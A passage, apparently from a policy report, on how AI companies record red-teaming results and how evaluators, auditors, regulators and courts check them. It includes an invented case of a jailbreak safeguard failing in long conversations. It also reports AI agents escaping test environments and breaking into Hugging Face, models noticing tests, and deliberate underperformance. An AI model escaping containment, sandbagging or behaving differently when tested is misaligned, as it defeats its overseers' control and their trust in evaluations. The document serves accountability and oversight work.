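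One proposal is to run two separate red-teaming exercises. After a data breach, the retailer Target conducted one investigation for business purposes and another at the direction of outside lawyers, and a court treated the second as privileged. An AI company could likewise have lawyers direct tests for legal risks such as copyright infringement, using different testers and sharing the results with only a few people. When this was proposed, no court had ruled on whether privilege would cover AI red-teaming done this way.

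Privilege probably would not do much to protect the tests in a Model Report. Courts don't protect routine business work just because a lawyer was involved, and testing that a company has to do for every release looks routine. Eichen and colleagues warn that showing even part of a red-team report to a regulator can forfeit privilege over related documents, so they advise disclosing as little as possible. They wrote before the Code existed, and a signatory that followed this advice could not meet Measure 7.3. Privilege also doesn't cover the underlying facts. Opposing lawyers can ask a tester under oath what the model did, even if the tester learned it only from a privileged report.

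A company can sensibly put facts, test results and engineering decisions in the ordinary record, and its lawyers' view of liability in a separate memo. Candour will still expose the company to further questions. After Anthropic disclosed three security incidents, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) sent a follow-up letter listing what the company had failed to answer fully. The office asked what period, models and types of test were covered by the 141,006 runs Anthropic had reviewed, and whether these three incidents were the only ones. A company that had disclosed nothing would not have received that letter, but a complete entry would have already answered the questions about the period, models and tests.

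### A weak entry and a strong one

The invented provider's communications team drafts this entry for the Model Report:

> Our experts red-teamed the model extensively. They found a potential weakness in extended interactions, and we strengthened our safeguards. Failures fell by more than 90 percent. We consider the remaining risk low.

Almost everything in the entry is true. Failures fell by 93 percent, but this was measured on the scripts that the engineers had used to build the repair. An official could not tell from the entry how often the safeguard still fails, which version the team tested, or what would make the provider change its mind. The entry's last sentence also contradicts the provider's own pass mark, which the entry leaves out.

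The chief risk officer replaces it with the following, in which all details are again invented:

| Item | Strong entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A user with no experience of breaking into computers gets help with an attack over a long conversation |
| Version | Complete product with the code tool on; version numbers of model, filter and system prompt; test dates |
| First results | Improvised long conversations: 28 failures in 200. Scripted: 60 in 1,000. Same final requests sent alone: 20 in 1,000 |
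| Cause | Filter judged each message by itself; refusal training contained few long conversations. 19 of the 60 failures remain unexplained |
| Change | Filter now reads the whole conversation; engineers added long conversations to the training |
| Retest | On 1,000 new scripts, failures fell from 71 to 22. On the old scripts they fell from 60 to 4, but engineers had used those to build the repair |
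| Uncertainty | 95% upper bound of about 3.1%. In the first scripted test, the model mentioned a possible test in 90 of 1,000 conversations |
| Side effect | Wrongly interrupted programming sessions rose from 6 to 15 in 2,000 |
| Limits of the safeguard | Skilled testers found a repeatable way around it in nine hours |
| Remaining risk | About 44 successful requests a year, or about 62 at the upper bound; the provider accepts at most 10 |
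| Samples | Five random conversations from each test, plus all 22 failures, through the AI Office's secure channel |
| Reassess if | Monitoring suggests more than 2,000 such requests a year, the model gets a new tool, or someone publishes a way around the filter |
| Decision | Chief risk officer refused to sign; release on hold; name and date |

The company's lawyer asks her to delete the 19 unexplained failures and the nine hours, because both would look terrible in a lawsuit. She refuses because the testers know both facts and would have to disclose them if asked under oath, and because omitting them would give the AI Office a misleading picture of the safeguard. She agrees to leave the explanation of the filter's weakness out of the public summary, since other products may have the same flaw, but she keeps the failure rates in it.

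## Using outside evaluators and auditors

Even the strong entry in the invented provider's Model Report comes from a company that wants to sell the model. Outsiders can check the entry in two ways. An evaluator tests the model, for instance by writing new long conversations and counting how often the safeguard fails. An auditor checks whether the company did what its documents say, such as whether the log contains 1,000 attempts and whether the provider set its pass mark before it saw the results.

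Auditors and evaluators can each miss problems the other would find. A company that fully complies with a weak Framework can pass an audit even if its model is dangerous. An evaluator may find nothing wrong with one version of a model and never learn that the company released another.

The Code of Practice requires evaluators, but its requirement for auditors is weak. In the Future of Life Institute's edition, Measure 8.1 calls for external assurance only "as appropriate" and gives third-party auditors a role only "if available".

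### When the Code requires outside evaluators

Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must have independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, as well as running their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and proper information security. The signatory must give them adequate access, information and time by the same standard as its own teams, so the Code's example of 20 business days applies to them too. The signatory may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts and results without permission, which makes it harder to train the model on the tests.

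Under one of two exceptions, a signatory may skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the signatory must foresee no materially different way for the harm to come about and know of nothing else that would materially raise the risk. The reference can be a model that was on the market before the Code came out, or one that has completed the full risk assessment and whose Model Report the AI Office has received. Outsiders need not have tested the reference model in either case, so one model without an outside evaluation could exempt a series of similar ones, as long as nobody has reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks unacceptable.

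The other exception is for signatories that can't find a qualified evaluator. They have to search early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. A company could abuse the exception by offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept. But it must justify the exception in its Model Report, and keeping the call and the replies would help it do so.

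An evaluator is independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and the signatory doesn't control its conclusions. The Code doesn't prohibit payment. A firm that earns 3 percent of its income from a signatory is probably independent, and one that earns 60 percent probably isn't, but the Code sets no limit on that share.

### Free access and publication after release

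Once a model is on the market, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must also let evaluators read the model's written reasoning, if available. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants.

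Signatories may not retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. To keep this protection, evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings. A longer delay is possible if it is "exceptionally necessary", for instance because publication would materially increase the risk. A company that has not yet fixed a jailbreak can often argue this, so evaluators should ask for an end date in writing.

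Appendix 3.5 contains no such limit for tests before release. Evaluators who run these tests often work under confidentiality agreements, and the Model Report includes their findings only as far as those agreements allow. Their right to publish is therefore weakest when publication could still influence the release.

### The AI Office's scoring system

The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on July 15, 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published that October, describes the feedback as positive but notes some concerns. Participants suggested clarifying the scoring and commented on how to score financial and management independence. The AI Office says its views may change as the field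 develops.

The system is for evaluators that companies hire. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the workshop excluded the experts whom the Commission itself may appoint to evaluate a model.

A public score would help a provider defend its choice of evaluator, which it must explain in the Model Report. The score could also favour the few organisations that already have a published track record. Much of this testing is confidential, so a capable newcomer may have little public work to show.

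### What each level of access reveals

The Code requires "adequate" access but leaves a lot of room for interpretation. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each including everything in the level below.

| Level | What evaluators get | What they can learn | What could go wrong |
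|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers and written reasoning; versions without refusals or filters; basic facts about training and safeguards | Obvious weaknesses, and roughly what the model can do | A dishonest evaluator could misuse the unprotected version |
| 2 | Further training on the evaluator's own data; the probabilities behind each word; the filters' responses; details of the company's test methods | More precise estimates, and abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out | Probabilities can reveal the model's size and design; leaked notes could help attackers |
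| 3 | The model's internal calculations; the filters themselves; full internal test reports; a breakdown of the training data | Hidden behaviour, including deliberate underperformance | An evaluator could reconstruct parts of the model; a leak could expose training methods |

Companies can reduce these risks by letting evaluators work through an interface, so that the model never leaves the company's servers, or by having them work on site with accounts that expire. Charnock and colleagues consider level 2 clearly achievable today. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried level 3 on a closed model.

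Charnock and colleagues also argue that level 1 access is the minimum under the Code. This looks too lenient, because the Code requires state-of-the-art techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and they themselves place the state of the art in access at level 2. They caution that following best practice isn't necessarily enough to comply.

### What companies have granted

The Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers covers what access outsiders had to models released in 2025. Much of it comes from the companies' own survey answers. The figure for Anthropic comes from Charnock and colleagues.

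| Company and model | Longest access before release | Versions outsiders received | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About a week | Pre-release versions, including an early one | Evaluators, after company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Two to three weeks | Early versions and final candidates; some without refusals or filters | Evaluators, after company review; no review for independent tests of the released model |
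| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three to five weeks | A preview version with filters off | Google's own experts wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than five weeks | A version without refusals or filters | Evaluators, after company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not stated | A version without refusals or filters | Evaluators, without approval, after release |

The institute found no mention from Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud of outside evaluation. Twenty business days are four weeks, so xAI met the Code's example, Google may have, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not. But neither xAI nor Google named its evaluators, so outsiders cannot check how independent the evaluators were or ask them what they found. A year later, Apollo Research had access to GPT-6 Astra for only three days.

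Companies have given outside evaluators more access to their models than information about them. For one evaluation, OpenAI told METR only that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This was better than nothing, but METR could not verify it. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes more information, such as filter scores, the design of safeguards and known weaknesses.

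### Evaluators inside the company

Outside tests of GPT-5 finished only after OpenAI's staff were using the model widely. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a nearly finished model come too late for some of the worst risks. Its example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose long before outsiders normally get access to a model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is preparing to work as an embedded evaluator, but its example is strong.

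Embedded evaluators get long-term access similar to that of employees. In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for such arrangements. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive this access and would publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners but objects that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so the access may widen.

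More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want companies to give evaluators the same access as highly privileged staff, private conversations with employees and direct contact with the board. They also want companies to embed several organisations and let them say where they disagree.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators in a company may achieve little if their findings barely affect decisions. Evaluators who share an office with developers for a year may also start to see problems the way the developers do. The AI Office will hold a workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* asks about rotating evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods. It also asks who should grade evaluators,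 how companies should settle disputes over the scope of an assessment, and whether reports should indicate if redacted material affects the conclusions.

### Money, publication and scarce expertise

Google pays its outside evaluators for their time. This doesn't disqualify them, since companies also pay the accountants who audit their books. But an evaluator might soften a finding to get the next contract. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter therefore rules out payment that depends on the findings, ownership by an AI company, and other significant business with one. Whether Accenture meets the last condition depends on what else it does for Anthropic. The letter also calls for funding that continues after an unflattering report, which is harder to arrange. A common fund that all developers pay into would probably work better than separate contracts, because no single company could cut an evaluator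 off.

Control over publication can matter as much as money. OpenAI has the final say on which parts of an evaluator's report appear in its system cards. The letter would let companies redact material only for a limited time and for listed reasons, which include security, privacy and intellectual property but not embarrassment. Under such a rule, a company could withhold the details of how someone got around a filter, but would have little basis for withholding the fact that it happened.

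There are also too few evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, wrote that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that without technical standards their methods differ. Scarcity weakens independence because the same people move between independent, industry and government roles. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, lists 18 writers and advisers. One has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the state office that receives developers' confidential risk summaries. Nothing suggests that any of them acted improperly, but a regulator looking for experts without industry ties has few to choose from.

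### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

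The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. An employee can break a legitimate confidentiality rule while talking to an approved evaluator, and a company can use such a rule to punish candour. The Code doesn't help much here, because Measure 3.5 protects the evaluators, and the passage on retaliation against staff in Measure 8.3 refers to information for the authorities, which METR is not. Before evaluators arrive, a company should put in writing what staff may tell them, through which channels,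 and who decides when it is unclear. That would protect employees who follow the rules and make a real breach easier to prove.

### Audits under state law

California's law only makes large developers disclose how they use outside assessors, so a company that used none can apparently comply by saying so. New York's law doesn't require audits either. *Trust but Verify* says California trusts companies to design their own safety practices while enabling government bodies to verify their claims, but that the state still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

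Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028. According to Morrison Foerster, it is the first state to require them.

How much these audits reveal will depend on the standard the auditors apply. If they only compare a developer's conduct with its own Framework, they will have almost nothing to check when its promises are vague. If the Framework promises a certain number of attempts, an auditor from an accounting firm could count them in the log but might not notice that the scripts were too easy, so the team also needs someone who can judge the quality of a test. Customers would learn much less from a published one-line opinion that the developer complied than from a list of the promises it broke. Developers have until 2028 to make their Frameworks specific enough to audit, although vague ones suit them better.

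### Government testers

Government institutes do not need developers' fees, so they avoid the problem of payment. They can also use classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that private testers lack, and they have found flaws that companies then fixed. The UK AI Security Institute describes joint guidance by several institutes that advises third-party evaluators on how to draw out a model's abilities and make results comparable. If private firms adopt it, their reports should become easier to compare.

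One objection is that governments lack the staff. When the Code came out, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and change its hiring rules. They cited as a model the British institute, which pays far more than usual for government work and recruits directly from AI companies. Hiring this way eases the staff shortage but worsens another problem, since the recruits may well return to those companies.

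Governments also have interests. Z.ai worked with an academy under China's industry ministry, and a ministry that wants its national companies to succeed is not neutral. The same doubt applies to any government that hopes to win an AI race or wants a model's hacking skills for its own agencies. In the United States, developers can decline to take part. The AI Office has the power to run its own evaluations, and Martino Lena mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside the companies.

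These objections support using private evaluators alongside government ones, but they give little reason to drop the government ones. A company that chooses and pays all of its testers has too much influence over what they find.

### Two findings in the invented case

The invented provider cannot use either of the Code's exceptions because its model is much better at programming than the previous one and two qualified firms answer its public call. It rejects one firm because that firm gets 45 percent of its income from the provider. The call and the tests take 20 business days each, so the outside evaluation takes at least eight weeks, although the head of product had planned for two.

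The evaluator gets level 2 access. The filter's scores show that in very long conversations the filter reads only the most recent part, because of a memory limit that the engineers had overlooked. This explains 14 of the provider's 19 unexplained failures. With level 1 access, the evaluator would have seen only that the longest conversations failed most often.

An auditor then compares the provider's records with its retest plan, which called for 1,000 new scripts by people who had not worked on the repair. The file histories show that one of the repair engineers wrote 40 of them, and the safeguard passed all 40. Excluding those scripts raises the failure rate only from 2.2 percent to 2.3 percent (22 of 960 conversations), but the provider still has to correct the Model Report and explain how the engineer's scripts got into the test.

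## How regulators and courts judge the record

The invented provider's chief risk officer, an outside evaluator and an auditor have all reviewed its file. An official or judge usually reads such a file later, often after something has gone wrong, and can ask only the questions the law allows.

### Five questions and who may ask them

| Question | What the reviewer compares | Who can ask it |
|---|---|---|
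| Is the record complete? | The file with the list of required contents | AI Office; California's attorney general, for the items SB 53 requires; national authorities, once the high-risk duties begin |
| Did the company follow its own procedure? | The Framework and test plan with the logs | California's attorney general; AI Office, for signatories of the Code; the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), if a broken promise misled consumers |
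| Was the method state of the art? | The tests with the best methods available at the time | AI Office; a court hearing a negligence claim, which would ask about reasonable care |
| Does the evidence support the conclusion? | The results with the reasons for release | AI Office; courts |
| Did the company keep the record up to date? | Dates of incidents and changes with dates of revisions | AI Office; California's attorney general, for changes to the Framework |

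Officials can check completeness, procedure and updating mostly by reading the record carefully. Even without training in machine learning, they can see that a plan called for 1,000 new scripts and that a repair engineer wrote 40 of them. Judging the method takes an expert, who must also ignore research published after the release.

SB 53 gives California little room to question whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusion, because the law requires the developer only to follow its own Framework and make truthful statements. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, could reject the developer's reasoning. Ziosi and colleagues list how detailed Frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make. That choice will largely determine how much the state can check.

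### What the AI Office can demand

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order changes (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that a company can be fined just for refusing an information request. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

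The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, lets officials ask for access to the source code, the model's weights and the servers it runs on. They can also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state while they use it. No private evaluator is known to have had this much access to a closed model. The Commission can also make the provider stop logging what the officials do, which keeps the company from learning the tests. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it has to consider whether they had a contract with any provider in the previous 12 months.

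The Commission can use these powers before it formally opens a case. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, it can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding. In an ordinary case, it sends the provider its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply. It may ignore replies that arrive after the deadline.

Twenty-one days is a short time for a company whose reasons for its decisions are scattered across emails and meeting notes, as the Code permits. The provider must also justify each confidentiality claim if the Commission asks, or officials may assume that the document contains no secrets. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of the conduct if it was continuous, and investigative steps interrupt that period. It can also reopen a closed case if it relied on incomplete or misleading information, so it could have reopened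 the invented provider's case if it had closed it on the basis of the 2 percent report.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

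Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quotes EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen as saying that the Commission asked companies how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright. In this account, Virkkunen mentions neither failure rates nor pass marks. The AI Office seems to have started by finding out whether the companies have working processes, which is a sensible first step but tells it little about whether any safeguard is effective.

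OpenAI and Anthropic then had to answer further questions about incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during testing. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). One topic was whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't escape.

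Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Neither an information request nor a formal investigation is a finding that a company broke the law.

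The AI Office has few people for this work. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Earlier in the year, Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe put the number working on AI safety at 40 out of 140. Both figures are far below the 100 that the lead drafters of the Code's safety chapter wanted. A team of this size can't repeat every provider's tests, so it will probably rely mostly on documents and test only a few models itself.

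The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool for the public, a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model. The customer with the hiring tool could use the last channel if the invented provider refused to tell it about the weakness in long conversations.

Enforcement for high-risk systems is less advanced. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025. The Commission is drafting a separate procedure for the AI systems it supervises itself. The Future of Life Institute, in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, supports most of the draft but asks for better protection of outsiders who give the Commission information.

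### Whether the Act reaches models inside a company

The October questions raised a legal problem because both companies' models were in testing when they broke out, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) gives two further reasons the Act may not apply. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before release, and a company becomes a provider only by placing a model on the market. An unreleased model may therefore have no provider to owe the duties in Article 55.

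Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes two views from the Euronews report. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". An unnamed Commission official partly agreed, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers there. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

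The comparison is good policy but doesn't fit the Act's text well. The Act's duties depend on whether a company places a model on the market, which it doesn't do when a model escapes. The exemption does exclude "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for a planned trial of a system outside the laboratory, for its intended purpose, and an agent breaking into another company's servers doesn't fit that description.

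The Commission has a stronger argument if the model was already on sale. According to Stan, one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. A provider owes the Article 55 duties for a model on the EU market, and poor containment of that model could be evidence that the provider assessed the risks badly. OpenAI could reply that an experimental version without safeguards is a different model. The Commission also has a rule on internal use that is essential to a service for others, but it would rarely cover a safety test. The Court of Justice will probably have to decide.

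A company would be unwise to keep worse records of its internal tests in the meantime, because California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns only internal tests.

### Technical standards as a yardstick

A reviewer needs a benchmark to judge whether a method was state of the art. For high-risk systems, this will eventually be a set of harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting. The first draft to go out for public comment, in October 2025, was prEN 18286, on quality management. A standard gives a provider the presumption of conformity only once it is finished and the Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal, so providers should check the listing before relying on one.

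For general-purpose models, the Code of Practice requires state-of-the-art methods but does not specify them, so in practice a provider's methods will be compared with those that other developers and government institutes have published. Since Anthropic and AISI publish results for attackers who adapt, a provider that tested only with fixed prompts would have to explain why.

Finished standards probably won't settle the hardest question either, which is how much risk is acceptable. Standards for management systems mostly describe how to organise work, and a company can do that perfectly and still accept too much risk. China's 90 percent mark is a rare exception.

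### The allegation under SB 53

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with California's AI safety law. In it, the company committed to assessing each new model for four risks (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assigning each risk a tier from one to three. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleges that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6, and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for these models do not mention the tiers.

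OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies. It assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. It describes the newer document as an explanation of how its practices match legal requirements. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

The reply leaves open whether OpenAI assigned the tiers. If it assigned them internally, the dispute is about publication, and OpenAI could argue that its system cards were an adequate summary. If it didn't, it broke a promise that SB 53 required it to keep. The nonprofit needed only public documents to raise the issue, and the attorney general could find out whether OpenAI assigned the tiers by requesting the assessments and checking whether they predate the releases.

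### California's lawsuit and the FTC's inquiry

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53, the state's AI safety law. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state had said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, which may partly explain the choice.

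California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company broke its own internal policies, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about how closely it watched its tests. It also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI allegedly admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both figures are right, OpenAI will have to explain how it chose which incidents to disclose.

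The complaint criticises OpenAI for deliberately removing safeguards from models during experiments, but the EU's Code requires signatories to give testers models with safeguards removed where appropriate. A provider can defend removing the safeguards if it also shows how it contained the model. Its test record should therefore describe how the test environment was isolated, who monitored the test, and what would have made them stop it.

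The state wants the court to end the alleged practices, require the return of any improper gains, and impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants' penalties would total $400,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled, which could make the total far larger. For a company of OpenAI's size, orders to end the alleged practices may matter more than the money.

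The FTC is investigating on a different legal basis, its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies on September 30 and sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for documents on safety incidents on October 14, according to news reports that Bot Mutiny summarises. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). In a deception case, the agency compares what a company told its customers with what its staff knew. If a company publicly claimed "rigorous testing" but its internal log showed a skipped test, the FTC could use the mismatch as early evidence of deception.

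| Matter | What the authority or accuser says | What the company says | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | OpenAI left out promised risk tiers (Midas Project) | OpenAI is confident that it complies | Allegation by a nonprofit |
| California's lawsuit | OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public | In August, OpenAI acknowledged that models had bypassed its controls and announced tighter isolation and monitoring | Complaint filed |
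| FTC inquiry | Possible harm to consumers | Anthropic says the inquiry could bring significant costs | Investigation |
| AI Office's requests | The documents the companies volunteered were insufficient | Both have replied | Commission assessing the replies |

None of these matters has led to a finding against either company. OpenAI's own admissions are stronger evidence than the complaint's account of its motives, which no court has tested yet.

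### Chatbots in court

Families of people who died or came to harm after long exchanges with a chatbot have sued the developers. They mostly argue that the product was defectively designed, that the company was negligent, or both.

Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant can pursue a design-defect claim in two ways. The claimant can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or that the design caused the injury. In the second case, the manufacturer then has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. To do so, a company would need evidence such as a risk register that lists rejected designs with test results. Without one, its engineers would have to reconstruct their reasons before a jury years later.

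In a negligence case, the jury decides whether the company took reasonable care against a danger it could foresee. If a test revealed the danger, that largely establishes that the company could foresee it, and the outcome then depends on what the company did next. A California jury can also award punitive damages if managers knew of a serious danger and consciously disregarded it.

The courts first had to decide whether a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used Character.AI. A federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She did not decide whether the design was defective. The company and Google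 agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence.

*Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old filed in San Francisco in August 2025, is closer to the invented case. They allege that OpenAI tested its model's handling of self-harm with single prompts, and that the model did very well on these but much worse in multi-turn conversations. They also allege that the company's systems flagged many of their son's messages but did not end the conversations. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT repeatedly told him to seek help. On the day of the lawsuit, the company acknowledged in a post, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions.

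OpenAI can present the flags as evidence that its monitoring system worked, and the parents can use them to argue that the company had a warning and didn't act on it. A log of flags is therefore a poor defence unless it also records how the company responded to them.

Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant can't use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence or a defect. The rule is meant to keep fear of lawsuits from discouraging companies from repairing safeguards. It doesn't protect tests or repairs from before the accident.

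The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI, will make it easier to bring claims over products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. If a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the company can try to prove otherwise. A company that can't produce its test logs could therefore lose a case that the logs might have helped it win.

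In January 2026, the UK regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X over sexualised images that people had made with its chatbot, Grok. One question was whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service. Dated versions of the assessment would answer that question quickly. Opening an investigation does not establish that X did anything wrong.

### A checklist for the invented provider's file

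The right-hand column describes the invented provider's file after the outside evaluation and the audit, with the release still on hold.

| Question | Where to look | The invented provider's file |
|---|---|---|
| Does the file include every test, even the embarrassing ones? | Raw logs, with abandoned attempts | Yes. It has both the 2 percent and the 14 percent results |
| Did the pass mark come before the results? | Dates on the pass mark and the first logs | Partly. It came after the first tests but before the repair |
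| Did the company follow its test plan? | File histories | No. A repair engineer wrote 40 of the new scripts |
| Did it test the version it wants to release? | Version numbers of model, filter and system prompt | Yes, but the next repair will create a new version |
| Was the method up to date? | Test plan and published methods from the same months | Mostly. Skilled attackers took part, but nobody timed them before the repair |
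| Did it try safer designs? | Risk register and trial results | Partly. It tried only a broad filter on the training data and hasn't tested a limit on conversation length |
| Does every step of the safety argument have evidence? | Reasons for proceeding | No. Nobody has tested how quickly staff would block a new way around the filter |
| Do the results support the decision? | Failure rate, upper bound and pass mark | They support holding the release and would not support going ahead |
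| Is the file current? | Changelog | Not yet. It needs the filter's memory limit and the corrected failure rate |
| Could the person who signs have refused? | Job description, minutes | Yes. The chief risk officer did refuse |

The corrected failure rate is 2.3 percent, with an upper bound of about 3.3 percent. The provider had decided to accept 10 successful requests for attack help a year, but at the corrected rate it should expect about 46, or about 65 at the upper bound.

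A reviewer with only a day could pick one of the 22 failures and follow it from the log to the grader's decision, the cause, the planned repair and the refusal to sign. If the records don't let the reviewer do this, the reviewer has reason to trust the summary tables less.

The most serious remaining gap is the untested response time. If a real attacker posted a working method online, the damage would depend on how fast the provider's staff noticed. The reviewer should send the file back and ask the provider to test this.

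## Whether these processes catch real failures

The checklist for the invented provider's file measures only the quality of a record, and there is little evidence on whether companies with good records do less harm.

### What good evidence would be

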